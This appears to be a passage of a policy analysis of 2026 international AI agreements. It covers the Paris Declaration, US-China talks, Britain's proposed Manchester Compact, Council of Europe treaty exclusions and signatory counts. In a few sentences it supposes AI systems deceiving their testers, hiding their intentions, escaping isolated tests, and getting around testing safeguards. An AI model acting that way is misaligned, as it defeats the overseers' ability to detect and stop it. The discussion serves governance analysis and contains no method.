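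Stanciuc (2026) reports in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* that CeSIA, a French AI-safety group, said the declaration lacks enforcement power. Stanciuc also points out that it sets no shared risk limits. Both criticisms are fair, because the declaration has no penalty for companies that break their shutdown promise, and the companies can all keep that promise while each runs a different level of risk.

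No signatory seems to have answered CeSIA publicly. One possible answer is in the declaration, where the signatories described their ambition as laying "the necessary foundations" and left binding standards to national authorities. They may reasonably have thought that rival companies would be more willing to sign a text about evaluations and alerts than one about limits. Stanciuc reports that LawZero, Yoshua Bengio's AI-safety organisation, supports the declaration, so researchers who take loss of control very seriously can still see value in it.

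In September, CeSIA had already backed a stronger measure, joining The Future Society and AI Safety Connect in calling for governments to limit recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help to build better AI systems with less and less human involvement. AI Safety Connect's *Statement on RSI 2026* (2026) comes from campaigners and does not commit any government. A limit on building AI differs from a promise to keep it under control, because a developer could break the limit even if its shutdown mechanisms worked perfectly.

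### What the United States and China agreed

American and Chinese officials discussed AI during economic and trade consultations shortly before President Xi's state visit to Washington in September. China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) describes the exchanges as candid, in-depth and constructive. Roytburg's *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (2026) calls them the two countries' first AI dialogue and contrasts them with Trump's public rejection of guardrails. At the White House on 24 September, Xi urged that AI stay "under human control" while Trump resisted curbs, according to The Business Times' *'Under human control'* (2026).

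The two governments then published matching accounts of what they had agreed, both quoted in ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). Apart from the name of the technology, the wording is so similar that negotiators probably settled it together.

| Point | American account | Chinese account |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the talks | "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" | "AI Dialogue" |
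| Purpose | To exchange views on risks and benefits | The same |
| Next exchange | By November 2026 | In November 2026 |
| Communication channel | For "SI incidents" | For "AI incidents" |

Both governments' written statements therefore cover only a dialogue and a channel for incidents. Either could help in a crisis, but neither limits what companies in the two countries may build.

The presidents met again in Shenzhen on 19 November and agreed to establish "minimum guardrails" for AI, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). The next day the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, told CNBC that they had also agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). This is the American account,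 and neither side has explained how the military understanding would work, as Udinmwen (2026) writes in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*. Such a rule covers only how armed forces use AI, so an army could follow it while developing ever more capable systems.

The Chinese wording makes clear that the "Super Intelligence Dialogue" between the United States and China is about AI in general, not specifically about whether to build superintelligence. According to CBS News's *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026), the White House said that the leaders had agreed to use the term "super intelligence". But *China, U.S. reach consensus on eight outcomes in Xi's visit* (2026), from China's state news agency Xinhua, uses "artificial intelligence". Trump said after Shenzhen that he and Xi had discussed superintelligence, but BigGo Finance reports that he didn't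 define the term, and he may likewise have meant AI in general.

### Britain's proposed Manchester Compact

Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, announced in September that Britain would use its 2027 presidency of the G20 to seek a global agreement on AI. He presented the country as an "honest broker" with ties to the EU, the United States and China, and said he was no "doom-monger" (Stanciuc, 2026, *Andy Burnham seeks global AI deal via UK G20 presidency*). He also argued that governments, not companies, should take the biggest decisions about AI (Koopman, 2026, *UK to champion global AI rulebook during G20 presidency*). Whether to build superintelligence would surely be one of those decisions, but he did not specify which governments should take it or how.

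On 30 November Burnham gave the plan more detail and a name. The world was approaching "a dangerous tipping point", he warned, at which AI could improve itself without human direction. In the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), he called on nations to rally behind the principle that "humans must always retain control over AI systems". The proposed Manchester Compact has four guardrails:

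- AI does what people want, and people can tell when it is going wrong and step in.
- Developers are open about risks and quick to report incidents, so that governments and the public know about them.
- Independent experts can check that developers are managing the risks.
- The public can be confident that AI serves good purposes and stays out of the hands of bad actors.

Burnham's warning was about how companies develop AI, but none of the guardrails limits self-improvement or sets a level of capability that developers should not exceed. Three of the guardrails broadly match the Paris Declaration's provisions on evaluation, incidents and misuse. The guardrail on intervention is the strictest because it covers both how AI behaves and people's ability to correct it.

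EconoTimes' *UK PM Burnham Puts Human Control of AI at Center* (2026) reports that Burnham is asking other governments to support the compact, which is not an agreed text. Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, is due to publish proposed international standards before the next G20 meeting in Miami. Those standards could be more precise than the guardrails and might include a limit. Krasodomski (2026) argues in *How the UK should push for safer AI* that the plan also needs American and Chinese support. Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) reports that Britain is putting international agreement ahead of its own AI law. Slow negotiations could therefore delay binding rules in Britain too.

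### Controlling a system and deciding to build it

A promise to keep an AI system under human control is about how people will manage it. The decision to build the system comes earlier and can depend on other things, such as who would benefit and whether the public agrees. In aviation, pilots must keep control of their aircraft, but a separate process determines whether a new design may carry passengers. Without that process, a manufacturer could sell an aircraft that no pilot could fly.

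The leaders' texts on AI include the principle that humans must retain control, which is similar to the rule for pilots. This principle leaves two cases open. A company might build a system without knowing whether it can control it, and find out only by running it. Or it might build a superintelligence that it controls completely. The second system would satisfy the principle because the company's managers are human, even if it gave them enormous power over everyone else.

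The open letter of October 2025 makes both safety and public support conditions for building superintelligence. None of the autumn texts requires public support.

### Does a strict control requirement imply a limit?

Someone who wants to stop superintelligence could argue that the leaders have already agreed to do so, perhaps without intending to. The argument would be that humans must always keep control of AI and nobody knows how to keep control of a superintelligence, so nobody may build one until somebody finds out how.

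The heads of Britain's AI Security Institute gave good evidence for the middle step in a letter to Burnham dated 29 November. They wrote that nobody yet knows how to make sure that a model "consistently acts as its developers intend", and that there is no reliable evidence that current techniques can ensure the safety of more capable systems. Faisal (2026) quotes both passages in *UK Warns AI Is Outpacing Human Oversight*.

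The institute's first statement also applies to today's models. Taken literally, the argument therefore implies that if control means ensuring that a model always does what its developers intend, the principle already forbids existing systems. Burnham and the Paris signatories cannot have meant that, since he hopes these systems will transform healthcare and they want to make them widely available.

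Control is better defined more modestly, as being able to notice when a system goes wrong and to correct or stop it. People can generally still do this with today's models, even though the models sometimes misbehave. It would be much less certain with a superintelligence, which might hide its intentions or act before anyone could respond. The requirement would then allow current AI and rule out superintelligence for now. This seems the most sensible way to read the principle, and a government could defend it without calling for an end to AI.

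The leaders did not decide whether a developer must show in advance that people could stop its system, or a regulator must show that they could not. Because reliable evidence is lacking, the first rule would block a project that the second would allow, so a developer would naturally prefer the second.

A developer could also argue that it is complying because it has not yet lost control. The Call for Control says AI must "remain" under control, and Burnham's version says humans must "retain" control. A company training a system on isolated computers could claim to have control throughout and promise to stop if that changed. This would be reasonable for most systems, since engineers learn what they have built by testing it. It is a poor defence for a system that can deceive its testers, a danger the Seoul ministers recognised in 2024, because the company might believe it had control until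 it needed to use it.

The argument gives governments a good reason to adopt a limit, but does not show that they have adopted one. Even if they accepted the argument, the limit would last only until somebody solved the problem of control, and it would not settle whether people want superintelligence at all.

Turning the principle into a limit would require a rule against training any system above a stated capability until an independent body has accepted evidence that people could stop the system. Governments would have to agree on the capability, the evidence and the body. The institution in the Call for Control could set the capability limit, decide what evidence is needed and serve as the independent body if its founders gave it the power to refuse permission for training as well as to convene meetings. The Paris signatories could act sooner, because they have already promised to comply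 with whatever safety standards their national authorities set.

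## What the agreements leave out: security, defence and research

The companies that signed the Paris Declaration in November 2026 promised to be able to shut down a model even during training. The Council of Europe convention, the only treaty among these texts, mostly doesn't apply at that stage. Article 3 excludes activities that protect national security, matters of national defence, and research on systems not yet available for use. Early work on a superintelligence would almost certainly fall into at least one of these categories, so the treaty's duties on risk assessment and oversight might not apply until somebody had already built it.

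### The wording of Article 3

The convention deals with security and defence in separate paragraphs. Under Article 3(2), a party "shall not be required to apply" the treaty to AI activities "related to the protection of its national security interests", so a government may still choose to apply it to its intelligence services. According to the Council of Europe's explanatory report, the exemption applies regardless of the type of entity carrying out the activity, so it can cover a private contractor as well as a spy agency.

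Article 3(2) grants the exemption "with the understanding that" these activities respect international law, including human rights, and the country's democratic institutions. The explanatory report adds that security measures that interfere with human rights need a basis in law and, where existing treaties require it, must be necessary and proportionate. But an "understanding" is a weak condition. A government that broke human-rights law in its security work would be liable under that law, but the convention leaves open whether it would also lose the exemption.

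The treaty still covers ordinary policing unless national security is at stake. It also covers "dual use" systems to the extent that their intended use is unrelated to national security.

Article 3(4) excludes national defence without conditions: "Matters relating to national defence do not fall within the scope of this Convention." The drafters copied the wording from the Council of Europe's founding Statute, which excludes defence from the organisation's work. They note that other international law still applies to military AI, but offer no guidance on systems with both military and civilian uses.

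Article 3(3) exempts research and development on AI systems "not yet made available for use", unless testing "or similar activities" are carried out in a way that could interfere with human rights, democracy and the rule of law. Article 13, which encourages supervised testing, and Article 25(2), which requires parties to exchange information about risks, still apply to exempt research. The paragraphs on security and defence preserve neither provision, so a government that learned of an alarming result in a military laboratory would have no duty under this treaty to warn anyone.

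The research exemption is temporary for most products. The drafters intended any system that becomes available for use to comply "in principle" with the convention, including in its design and development. A company that plans to release a model therefore has a reason to document its training properly, but the exemption may never end for a model that stays inside the company.

The first drafts of the Council of Europe's convention on AI did not have this gap. Stoyanova (2025), in *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, traces the changes and quotes an early scope clause that covered the design, development and application of AI by both public and private actors.

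### Who decides whether an exclusion applies

The convention doesn't say who decides whether an activity falls outside it, so each government first decides for its own activities. The Conference of the Parties can recommend a different interpretation but cannot impose one. Domestic oversight bodies are of little help, because the treaty creates no obligations for them to oversee when an activity falls outside it.

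Other governments might not even find out, because the parties' regular reports need not cover the security exemption, as Ævarsdóttir objected.

In research, whether a test could interfere with human rights depends on what the model can do and how well the company has isolated it. The developer has this information, and the convention does not itself make companies disclose it, so a government would need a national law to find out whether the convention applied.

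### Training and internal use in a company

If a country applies the convention fully to private firms, as Norway has said it will, a company there could still plan a superintelligence, collect data and train the model without being covered, unless the exception for testing applied. These activities are all research and development on a system not yet available for use, which the convention excludes.

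That exception has a low threshold, since it applies to any test with the "potential" to interfere with human rights. A critic could argue that every test of a superintelligence has this potential, because an escape might kill people, and that a training run is a "similar activity", because developers test the model repeatedly during it. The Call for Control supports this argument by citing incidents in which AI systems had already got around testing safeguards.

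The company would answer that the exception depends on how a test is carried out, so a properly isolated test remains exempt. It could add that if every test of a powerful model triggered the exception, little would be left of the exemption for frontier research. Both points are fair, and a reasonable middle position is that an isolated test is exempt only while the company has good grounds to think the isolation will hold. Once a model is known to be able to get around such barriers, further testing has the potential to cause harm and the treaty should apply, although by then the model has already been built.

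Internal use is harder to classify because the convention doesn't define "made available for use". The phrase appears next to "supply" in the list of lifecycle stages, which suggests that it means handing the system to somebody else. But the words don't require a customer, and a model that hundreds of employees use every day is available for use on any ordinary reading.

The answer matters most for automated AI research, which Scher and colleagues see as a possible route to superintelligence. When a company has one model design the next, the new model is clearly still in development, but the older one is arguably in use. If it is, the government would have to ensure that someone assessed the risks of using it this way. The company could reply that internal trials are a normal part of development, and nothing in the explanatory report rules that out.

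Article 19, on public debate, probably still applies despite the research exemption, because the exemption covers "research and development activities" and a public consultation about whether to build something is not one.

### A system built by or for a government

The convention does not cover a superintelligence that a defence ministry builds for military purposes at any stage, from planning to use, even if the ministry hires a company to do the work. Normally, the convention is strictest when a company acts for the state because, as Stoyanova explains, public authorities remain responsible for tasks they delegate. The convention could therefore apply in full to a developer's work for a health ministry but not at all to the same developer's work for the army.

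National security can be interpreted more broadly than defence. A government that feared a rival would build superintelligence first could claim that an entire civilian project protects its national security. Officials already think of commercial models as a national-security matter. In June 2026, for example, the US government restricted two of Anthropic's models on those grounds.

The explanatory report says the exemption applies "only if and insofar" as the activities relate to national security. This works well for uses of AI, since an agency's surveillance would be exempt while a hospital's use of the same model would not. But the rule is hard to apply to training, because a single training run produces the model for every purpose. The report's comment on dual-use systems suggests that a run with a real civilian purpose should stay within the treaty, but such a run would usually fall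 under the research exemption.

| Situation | Does the convention apply? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| A company plans and trains a system | Mostly no | Research exemption |
| A company tests a system that might escape | Arguably yes | Exception for testing that could interfere with human rights |
| A company's staff use an unreleased system | Unclear | No definition of "made available for use" |
| A company releases the system | Yes, including its design and development | The research exemption ends |
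| A security service or its contractor builds or uses it | Only if the government chooses | Article 3(2) |
| A defence ministry or its contractor builds or uses it | No | Article 3(4) |
| Security agencies and civilians use the same model | Yes, for the civilian uses | Drafters' comment on dual-use systems |

Wherever the table has "yes" for a private company, the result also depends on how its government has chosen to treat the private sector.

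### The same exclusions in the EU's AI Act

The Dutch Treaty Database records that the EU applies the convention to private companies through its AI Act, so the Act's exclusions matter as well.

The Act does not apply to systems that people sell or use "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes" (text reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya). This exclusion is narrower than the convention's, which uses the words "related to". Under one of the Act's recitals, which explain the reasons for its rules, the Act applies to a military system if somebody uses it for civilian or police work, even temporarily (also reproduced by Mishcon de Reya). A general-purpose superintelligence with any civilian customers would therefore be unlikely to qualify for the exclusion.

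European lawmakers agreed on this wording late in their negotiations. *The AI Act National Security Exception*, an analysis on Verfassungsblog, argues that the wording goes against earlier EU case law and that a future court ruling could narrow it. The analysis also considers national security, which the Act excludes, hard to separate in practice from public security, which the Act covers.

The Act excludes any research, testing or development before a company puts a system or model on the market or into service. Apollo Research, an AI-safety organisation, concludes that experiments, the main training run and later improvements all fall outside the Act, but it thinks the exclusion ends with any deployment, internal or external. On this reading, the Act would be clearer than the convention, although Apollo Research still sees some uncertainty over general-purpose models used inside a company.

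Another recital is relevant to automated AI research. As quoted by the AI Act Explorer, a website on the legislation, it says the Act covers an AI system used for research unless its maker developed it specifically for scientific research and put it into service solely for that purpose. A company that used its general coding model to speed up its own AI work would have trouble claiming this exemption. A company that built a system solely for AI research would have a better case, if commercial research counts as scientific.

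Parts of the Act do apply to development. Lexis+ reports that a European Commission question-and-answer paper says certain duties on providers of general-purpose models, including notification, relate to the development stage. Regulators could learn from a notification that a very large model was coming, but the duty to notify would not give them a reason to refuse it.

The convention covers any pre-release testing that might interfere with human rights, but the Act's research exclusion exempts testing unless it takes place in real-world conditions. The Act therefore does not cover a dangerous test in a closed laboratory. The EU's declaration on private actors does not mention development either. A laboratory test from which a superintelligence might escape could therefore fall under the convention but not under the main law that the EU relies on to carry it out.

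### The voluntary texts

The OECD AI Principles have no exclusion for security, defence or research, and they don't mention the military. Read literally, they apply to the armed forces, because a modern defence ministry deploys and operates AI, which makes it an "AI actor". The principle that people should be able to override a harmful system would then cover a military superintelligence in training. A defence ministry would probably reply that the OECD is an economic organisation and did not write the principles for armies, and the text doesn't settle the question.

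The G7's Hiroshima code has no such exclusions. The Bletchley and Seoul leaders' declarations don't mention the military, but they don't exclude it or limit their scope to civilian AI.

A few clauses in the other declarations are narrower. The Seoul ministers' reference to "commercially or publicly available" models leaves out secret military systems and companies' internal ones. The signatories of the Paris Declaration agreed to publish only non-sensitive findings from evaluations, so a government could withhold any related to defence. The US–China understanding on military decisions, by contrast, covers nothing civilian.

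Governments probably wrote explicit exclusions into the binding texts because those texts create duties. They can leave the military unmentioned in a declaration that creates none. A treaty on superintelligence would require them to decide whether it covered their own armed forces, and the convention suggests that many would want an exemption.

### Why governments wanted the exclusions

The governments' full reasons for these exclusions are not known outside the negotiations. When Stoyanova asked the secretariat for the states' positions in April 2025, it replied that they were not public. The clearest official justification is in the recitals to the EU's AI Act, and it probably reflects what many delegations thought.

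The first argument for leaving out national security is sovereignty. Under the EU treaties, national security remains the sole responsibility of each member state. The recital also cites the "operational needs" of security work. Secrecy is an obvious example, since an intelligence service could hardly give the targets of an investigation the information that is due to people affected by AI under Article 14 of the convention.

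According to the recital reproduced by the AI Act Explorer, public international law is the more appropriate framework for military AI, particularly where lethal force is involved. The laws of war already restrict how armies fight, and a human-rights organisation with no mandate over defence would be poorly suited to rewriting them. This argument is good for weapons but less convincing for superintelligence, because the laws of war mainly govern how armies use force, and the danger from superintelligence could arise in a laboratory in peacetime.

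Governments also wanted a treaty that many countries could join. The Global Governance Institute's *The Council of Europe’s draft AI Treaty* (2024) describes a familiar trade-off in human-rights treaties between strict terms and wide ratification. Washington was only partly responsible for the exclusions. Digital Watch's *Convention on AI faces further dilution following deadlock in negotiations* attributes the carve-outs for security and defence to the European Commission, which wanted the convention to match the AI Act. *Understanding the Scope of the Council of Europe Framework Convention on AI* (Babická and Giacomin, 2024) also reports that the Commission lobbied for an explicit exclusion.

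The research exemption has a simpler rationale. A hiring tool still in development has not affected any applicants, and checking every experiment would be expensive. If employers later use the tool, the convention then covers how its makers designed it. This is a sensible way to regulate most software, but it depends on the assumption that a system can do no serious harm before its release, which people worried about superintelligence doubt.

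### The objections

About a hundred organisations signed the *Open Letter to Council of Europe AI Convention Negotiators* (2024), which called on governments to reject blanket exemptions for national security and defence. The signatories included EUROMIL, which represents military associations and trade unions, so the opposition included people with ties to the military.

The Conference of INGOs (CINGO), which represents non-governmental organisations at the Council of Europe, made the most careful version of the argument. Its *Limitations Related To National Security In CoE Framework Convention on AI* (2023) points out that the European Convention on Human Rights already lets governments restrict certain rights on national security grounds, provided that the restriction has a basis in law and is necessary and proportionate. CINGO proposed that the AI treaty either use the same test or not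 mention national security, leaving the balance to national courts.

CINGO anticipated that governments might argue an exemption from the AI treaty changes nothing, because existing human-rights law still applies. It answered that countries such as the United States, Canada, Japan and Israel are not bound by the European convention, so the convention gives no protection against their security services. This is true but a little overstated, because all four have ratified the UN's civil and political rights covenant, which CINGO itself cites as containing similar limits. However, they have nothing like the European Court of Human Rights to enforce it.

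Ævarsdóttir was willing to compromise on private companies but not to accept a full exemption for national security. She cited as a precedent the Council of Europe's updated data-protection convention, which covers security work with some exceptions. Her committee proposed deleting the separate paragraph on defence and letting parties restrict the AI treaty only where AI activities were "necessary" to protect security or defence. She accepted that the Council's Statute excludes defence from its remit, but argued that human-rights treaties still apply when military activity interferes with people's rights. The Committee of Ministers adopted the treaty with the exclusions for national security and defence intact.

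If the text had said "necessary", a government building superintelligence in secret would have had to argue that its security required it, whereas now it only has to show a connection to its security. But the government would still have been the first judge of that argument, and courts would have had little to examine, since a training run does not restrict any particular person's rights until something goes wrong.

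The research exemption, the one most likely to cover a superintelligence, attracted much less opposition. The open letter and the CINGO paper don't mention it, and none of the eleven amendments from Ævarsdóttir's committee would have changed it. Ævarsdóttir records that Amnesty International did ask for the exemption's removal. After the treaty's adoption, Babická and Giacomin of the International Commission of Jurists warned that without early checks, developers could create technologies that violate human rights by default. They urged governments to apply the treaty to research as far as possible, which Article 22 allows them to do under national law.

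In a statement before the final round of talks, the EU's data-protection authority (EDPS, 2024) objected that the draft was too general and had no "red lines" prohibiting unacceptable AI applications. It did not discuss the exemptions for security or research. As a model, it suggested the Council of Europe's convention on biomedicine, including the protocol that prohibits any attempt to create a cloned human being, wherever it takes place. A research exemption would have made that protocol pointless. The Council of Europe has therefore already written a rule against creating something, binding on the states that chose to accept it.

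## Who has joined and who has not

A treaty on superintelligence would bind only the states that accepted it, as is the case with the Council of Europe's ban on human cloning. The United States and China have backed the Bletchley and New Delhi declarations and the UN's main AI resolutions, but none of these requires them to restrict what their companies build. The Council of Europe's AI convention is not yet in force.

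The table gives the latest totals for each text. A dash means that the text was not open to that participant.

| Text and date | Total | US | China | EU | UK | India | Russia | Leading AI companies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OECD AI Principles, May 2019 | 47 or 48 adherents | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | No | No | — |
| UNESCO Recommendation, November 2021 | 193 member states | No | Yes | — | Yes | Yes | Yes | — |
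| Hiroshima principles and code, October 2023 | G7 and the EU | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | No | No | Reports from Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI |
| Bletchley Declaration, November 2023 | 28 countries and the EU | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | — |
| UN resolutions, March and July 2024 | Consensus | Yes | Yes | — | Yes | Yes | Yes | — |
| Seoul leaders' declaration, May 2024 | 10 countries and the EU | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | No | No | — |
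| Seoul ministerial statement, May 2024 | 27 countries and the EU | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | — |
| Seoul company commitments, May 2024 | 20 companies | — | — | — | — | — | — | Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI, xAI |
| Council of Europe convention, September 2024 | 21 signatories, 1 ratification | Signed | No | Ratified | Signed | No | No | — |
| UN Global Digital Compact, September 2024 | Adopted without a vote | Yes | Yes | — | Yes | Yes | Objected | — |
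| Paris summit statement, February 2025 | About 60 countries and organisations | No | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | No | — |
| New Delhi declaration, February 2026 | 91 countries and organisations | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Unconfirmed | — |
| World AI Cooperation Organization agreement, July 2026 | 38 founding members | Not named | Ratified | Not named | Not named | Not named | Signed | — |
| Call for Control, September 2026 | 20 countries, soon 26 | No | No | Commission president only | No | Not on first list | Not on first list | — |
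| Paris Declaration, November 2026 | 9 governments, 9 companies | No | No | No | Yes | No | No | Anthropic, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI |
| San Francisco Declaration, November 2026 | 10 governments | Yes | No | No | Yes | Yes | No | — |

### The convention is short of ratifications

On 23 October 2026, the Dutch Treaty Database listed 21 signatories and one ratification for the Council of Europe convention. Albania was the latest to sign, in June, according to the Council of Europe. The Law Gazette, a British legal magazine, reports that the convention enters into force three months after five signatories, including at least three Council of Europe member states, have ratified it.

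The only ratification is the EU's, which the Council of Europe recorded at a ministerial meeting in Chișinău on 15 May 2026. It counts towards the five ratifications the treaty needs, but not towards the three that must come from Council of Europe member states, because the EU is not one. The treaty needs at least four more. It takes effect on the first day of the month after a three-month wait ends, so even if all four had arrived the day after the October register, it would not have entered into force until 1 February 2027.

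Some web pages misstate the treaty's status, so their claims are worth checking against the register. For example, an August 2025 update to *Council of Europe Opens Historic AI and Human Rights Treaty for Signatures* (Werner, 2024) wrongly gives 1 November 2025 as the date of entry into force and lists Britain, France and Norway as having ratified. The register shows that Britain and Norway have only signed, and that France has not signed in its own name.

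Fifteen of the Council of Europe's 46 member states have signed, none of them EU members. EU countries have left signing to the Union, whose agreements bind them under EU law. The other countries that have signed are the United States, Canada, Japan, Israel and Uruguay. Russia left the Council in 2022, after its full-scale invasion of Ukraine, and has not signed.

Ratification by Andorra, San Marino, Liechtenstein and Iceland would be enough to bring the convention into force, but would add no country with a leading AI developer. Ratification by Britain would matter more, but the government seems in no hurry. In the House of Lords on 23 June 2026, a member asked when it would ratify. The minister gave no date, replying that the convention was flexible and created no new human-rights obligations (Hansard, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026).

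### Counting supporters of the voluntary standards

The OECD counted 47 adherents to its AI Principles when it revised them in May 2024. Al Riyadh Daily's *Kingdom Joins OECD Recommendation on AI, First International Standard in Field* counts Saudi Arabia among ten adherents from outside the organisation. With the OECD's 38 members, that makes 48. China, India and Russia are not adherents, but all three belong to the G20, whose leaders in 2019 welcomed principles drawn from the OECD's. They have therefore supported much of the content politically without joining the process that reviews how governments apply it.

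Only the G7 and the EU agreed on the Hiroshima principles and code. In May 2024, Japan launched a Friends Group for other countries that wanted to support them. The group had 57 countries and one region in October 2025, according to the *Latest Update on the Hiroshima AI Process Friends Group and Partners' Community* (2025) from Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications. By March 2026, the Hiroshima AI Process Friends Group (2026) counted 66 countries and regions, along with 38 partner organisations.

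Membership requires little of a government, since the group describes itself as a voluntary framework for countries "supporting the spirit" of the process. Its plan for 2026 consists mostly of workshops, training courses and websites. Only one listed project, a workshop on risk modelling run by the European nonprofit SaferAI, concerns large-scale risks from frontier AI.

Fewer organisations have filed reports under the code. CAIDP's *Hiroshima AI Process* puts the total at 25 on 4 May 2026. The first 17 reports, published in April 2025, came from Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI, several Japanese technology companies and a South Korean preparatory school, among others. That group did not include Meta, xAI, Mistral AI or any Chinese company. The total is a poor measure of frontier AI coverage, because a report from a school counts the same as one from OpenAI.

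### Why the United States and Britain refused in Paris

China signed the Bletchley Declaration in 2023 but neither of the two government texts from the Seoul summit in 2024. China and India endorsed the statement from the Paris summit in February 2025, but the United States and Britain, which had signed the Seoul texts, refused.

The American government gave no detailed explanation, but Vice President JD Vance told the summit that excessive regulation could kill a transformative industry. Britain objected that the statement lacked practical clarity on global governance and did not adequately address national security.

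The Paris statement set no limits on superintelligence, so neither refusal to sign it was a rejection of such limits. Britain's complaint could be used to argue for a stronger text, but it was about security in general, not loss of control.

Both countries joined the New Delhi declaration a year later. They had little reason to refuse. CADE's *AI Impact Summit in New Delhi adopts declaration* describes the text as voluntary and non-binding, with a reference to respect for national sovereignty.

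Published totals for the New Delhi declaration differ because countries kept joining. It had 88 endorsers on 21 February 2026, and Bangladesh, Costa Rica and Guatemala then brought the number to 91, according to Construction World's *More Countries Join New Delhi Declaration On AI Impact*. Both figures include international organisations such as the EU and the International Fund for Agricultural Development, as CADE notes, so at most 89 of the 91 endorsers are countries.

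### Who backed the autumn texts on control

The Call for Control also gained signatories after publication. The President of the Republic of Finland published it with leaders from 20 countries and left it open for others to endorse. Four days later the list had grown to 26 countries, including France, which joined on 23 September. Perspektif's *26 Ülkeden Yapay Zekâ İçin Küresel Denetim Çağrısı* (2026), an article in a Turkish-language magazine, reports that the United States, China, Britain, Italy and Poland had still not signed, and that the Commission president's signature does not commit every EU country.

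The first list of backers included Kenya, South Africa, Kazakhstan, Singapore and the United Arab Emirates, so support for the call extends beyond Europe. But the two countries whose companies lead frontier AI have not joined it.

According to the Dutch Ministry of Foreign Affairs, nine governments and nine companies signed the Paris Declaration of November 2026. The governments are Bahrain, Britain, Canada, Finland, France, Japan, the Netherlands, Norway and Sierra Leone. The companies are Anthropic, Black Forest Labs, Cohere, Domyn, Hugging Face, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI and Synthesia. Stanciuc instead lists six governments and ten companies, omitting Britain, Japan and Sierra Leone and adding the Japanese developer Sakana AI.

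US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent took part in the Paris discussions, but the United States did not sign. Stanciuc reports that Google, Meta and China did not sign either.

Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI accepted the declaration, but the US government did not. This weakens the clause on strict compliance with safety standards, because the clause depends on national authorities to set or recognise those standards, and the US government has made no promise under the declaration to write them. The signatory governments could apply rules to American companies that operate in their countries, but they would find it much harder to regulate a training run in Texas.

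Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI have participated most fully in the voluntary company schemes. They made the Seoul commitments, reported under the Hiroshima code and signed in Paris. Google did the first two. Meta and xAI made the Seoul commitments, but they were not among the first companies to report under the Hiroshima code and are not on the list of Paris signatories. Three Chinese companies made the Seoul commitments, but DeepSeek, one of China's best-known developers, did not.

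### China's new organisation

China has meanwhile set up its own AI body. On 16 July 2026, 29 countries signed an agreement in Shanghai to create the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, an intergovernmental body that will have its headquarters in the city. Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026) lists Russia, Indonesia, Pakistan and Kazakhstan among the signatories. AsiaOne's *29 countries sign agreement to establish global AI co-operation body* (2026) adds Brazil, Cuba, Venezuela, Serbia and Belarus, and reports ten African and twelve Asian signatories.

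China's legislature ratified the agreement on 6 November (Xinhua, *China passes law against cross-border corruption*, 2026). Three days later, a foreign ministry spokesman said that China was the first country to ratify it and that 38 countries had become founding members (曹 and 孙, *外交部：欢迎并期待更多国家加入世界人工智能合作组织*, 2026).

This agreement is an important addition to the twelve instruments listed at the start because it is a treaty. It creates an organisation, but published accounts mention no limit on what members may build. Its stated aims are to promote cooperation and make AI beneficial, safe and fair. The spokesman emphasised practical cooperation and capacity-building for countries of the global South.

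The organisation could take up superintelligence later, since the word "safe" is broad enough to cover it. Any rule it made would cover China and Russia, which most of the other texts on frontier risk do not, but would cover the United States only if it joined. Kazakhstan is so far unusual in backing both the Shanghai agreement and the Call for Control.

### The United Nations

Nearly every country is a member of the UN, and its texts on AI have the widest support of any. The General Assembly adopted its first resolution on safe and trustworthy AI by consensus in March 2024. The United States led the drafting, and China was among the 123 co-sponsors. That July the Assembly adopted a Chinese-led resolution on helping countries build AI capacity, with 145 co-sponsors, including the United States and the rest of the G7. *AI Diplomacy*, from the Ministry of Foreign Affairs of Japan, lists both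 totals.

Neither resolution mentions superintelligence. The March resolution, which covers only non-military AI, calls on states to refrain from or stop using AI systems that cannot comply with human-rights law or that pose undue risks to human rights. Like the convention's clause on bans, this applies to using a system, not to building it.

In September 2024 governments adopted the Global Digital Compact, an annex to a wider UN agreement called the Pact for the Future, after Russia tried and failed to amend the pact. The compact does not mention superintelligence either. Governments agreed in it to create a scientific panel on AI and a regular dialogue between governments. The General Assembly settled the terms of both by consensus in August 2025.

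The panel is the closest thing the UN has to a body that could study superintelligence. Its forty experts are to assess the evidence on AI's risks and opportunities in reports that inform policy but do not prescribe it. They could examine whether anyone knows how to control a superintelligence, but they could not tell governments to forbid one. Their mandate also excludes military AI. The United States no longer supports the panel, and in February 2026 it voted against appointing the members, whom the General Assembly approved by 117 votes to 2.

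The first dialogue took place in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026, and the panel released a preliminary report there. *A Defining Moment for the United Nations and the Future of AI* (Hickok, Rotenberg and colleagues, 2026) highlights the report's evidence on human-rights violations, harm to women and children, and the erosion of democratic institutions. At the same meeting, Secretary-General António Guterres announced a child-safety pledge, an AI fund, a capacity-building network and an environmental transparency initiative. These findings and measures concern harms and inequalities that people already face and do not directly address whether to build more capable systems.

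The principle behind the autumn declarations was not new at the UN. Hickok and colleagues note that Guterres has often said AI must always remain under human control. The Security Council met to discuss AI on 23 September 2026, but the United States, China and Russia can each veto its decisions, and President Trump had rejected global control of AI the day before.

UNESCO, the UN's agency for education, science and culture, has almost the same reach. All of its members adopted its Recommendation on AI ethics in 2021, when the United States was outside the organisation. The United States rejoined in 2023 and is due to leave again at the end of December 2026.

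### Countries with no part in any initiative

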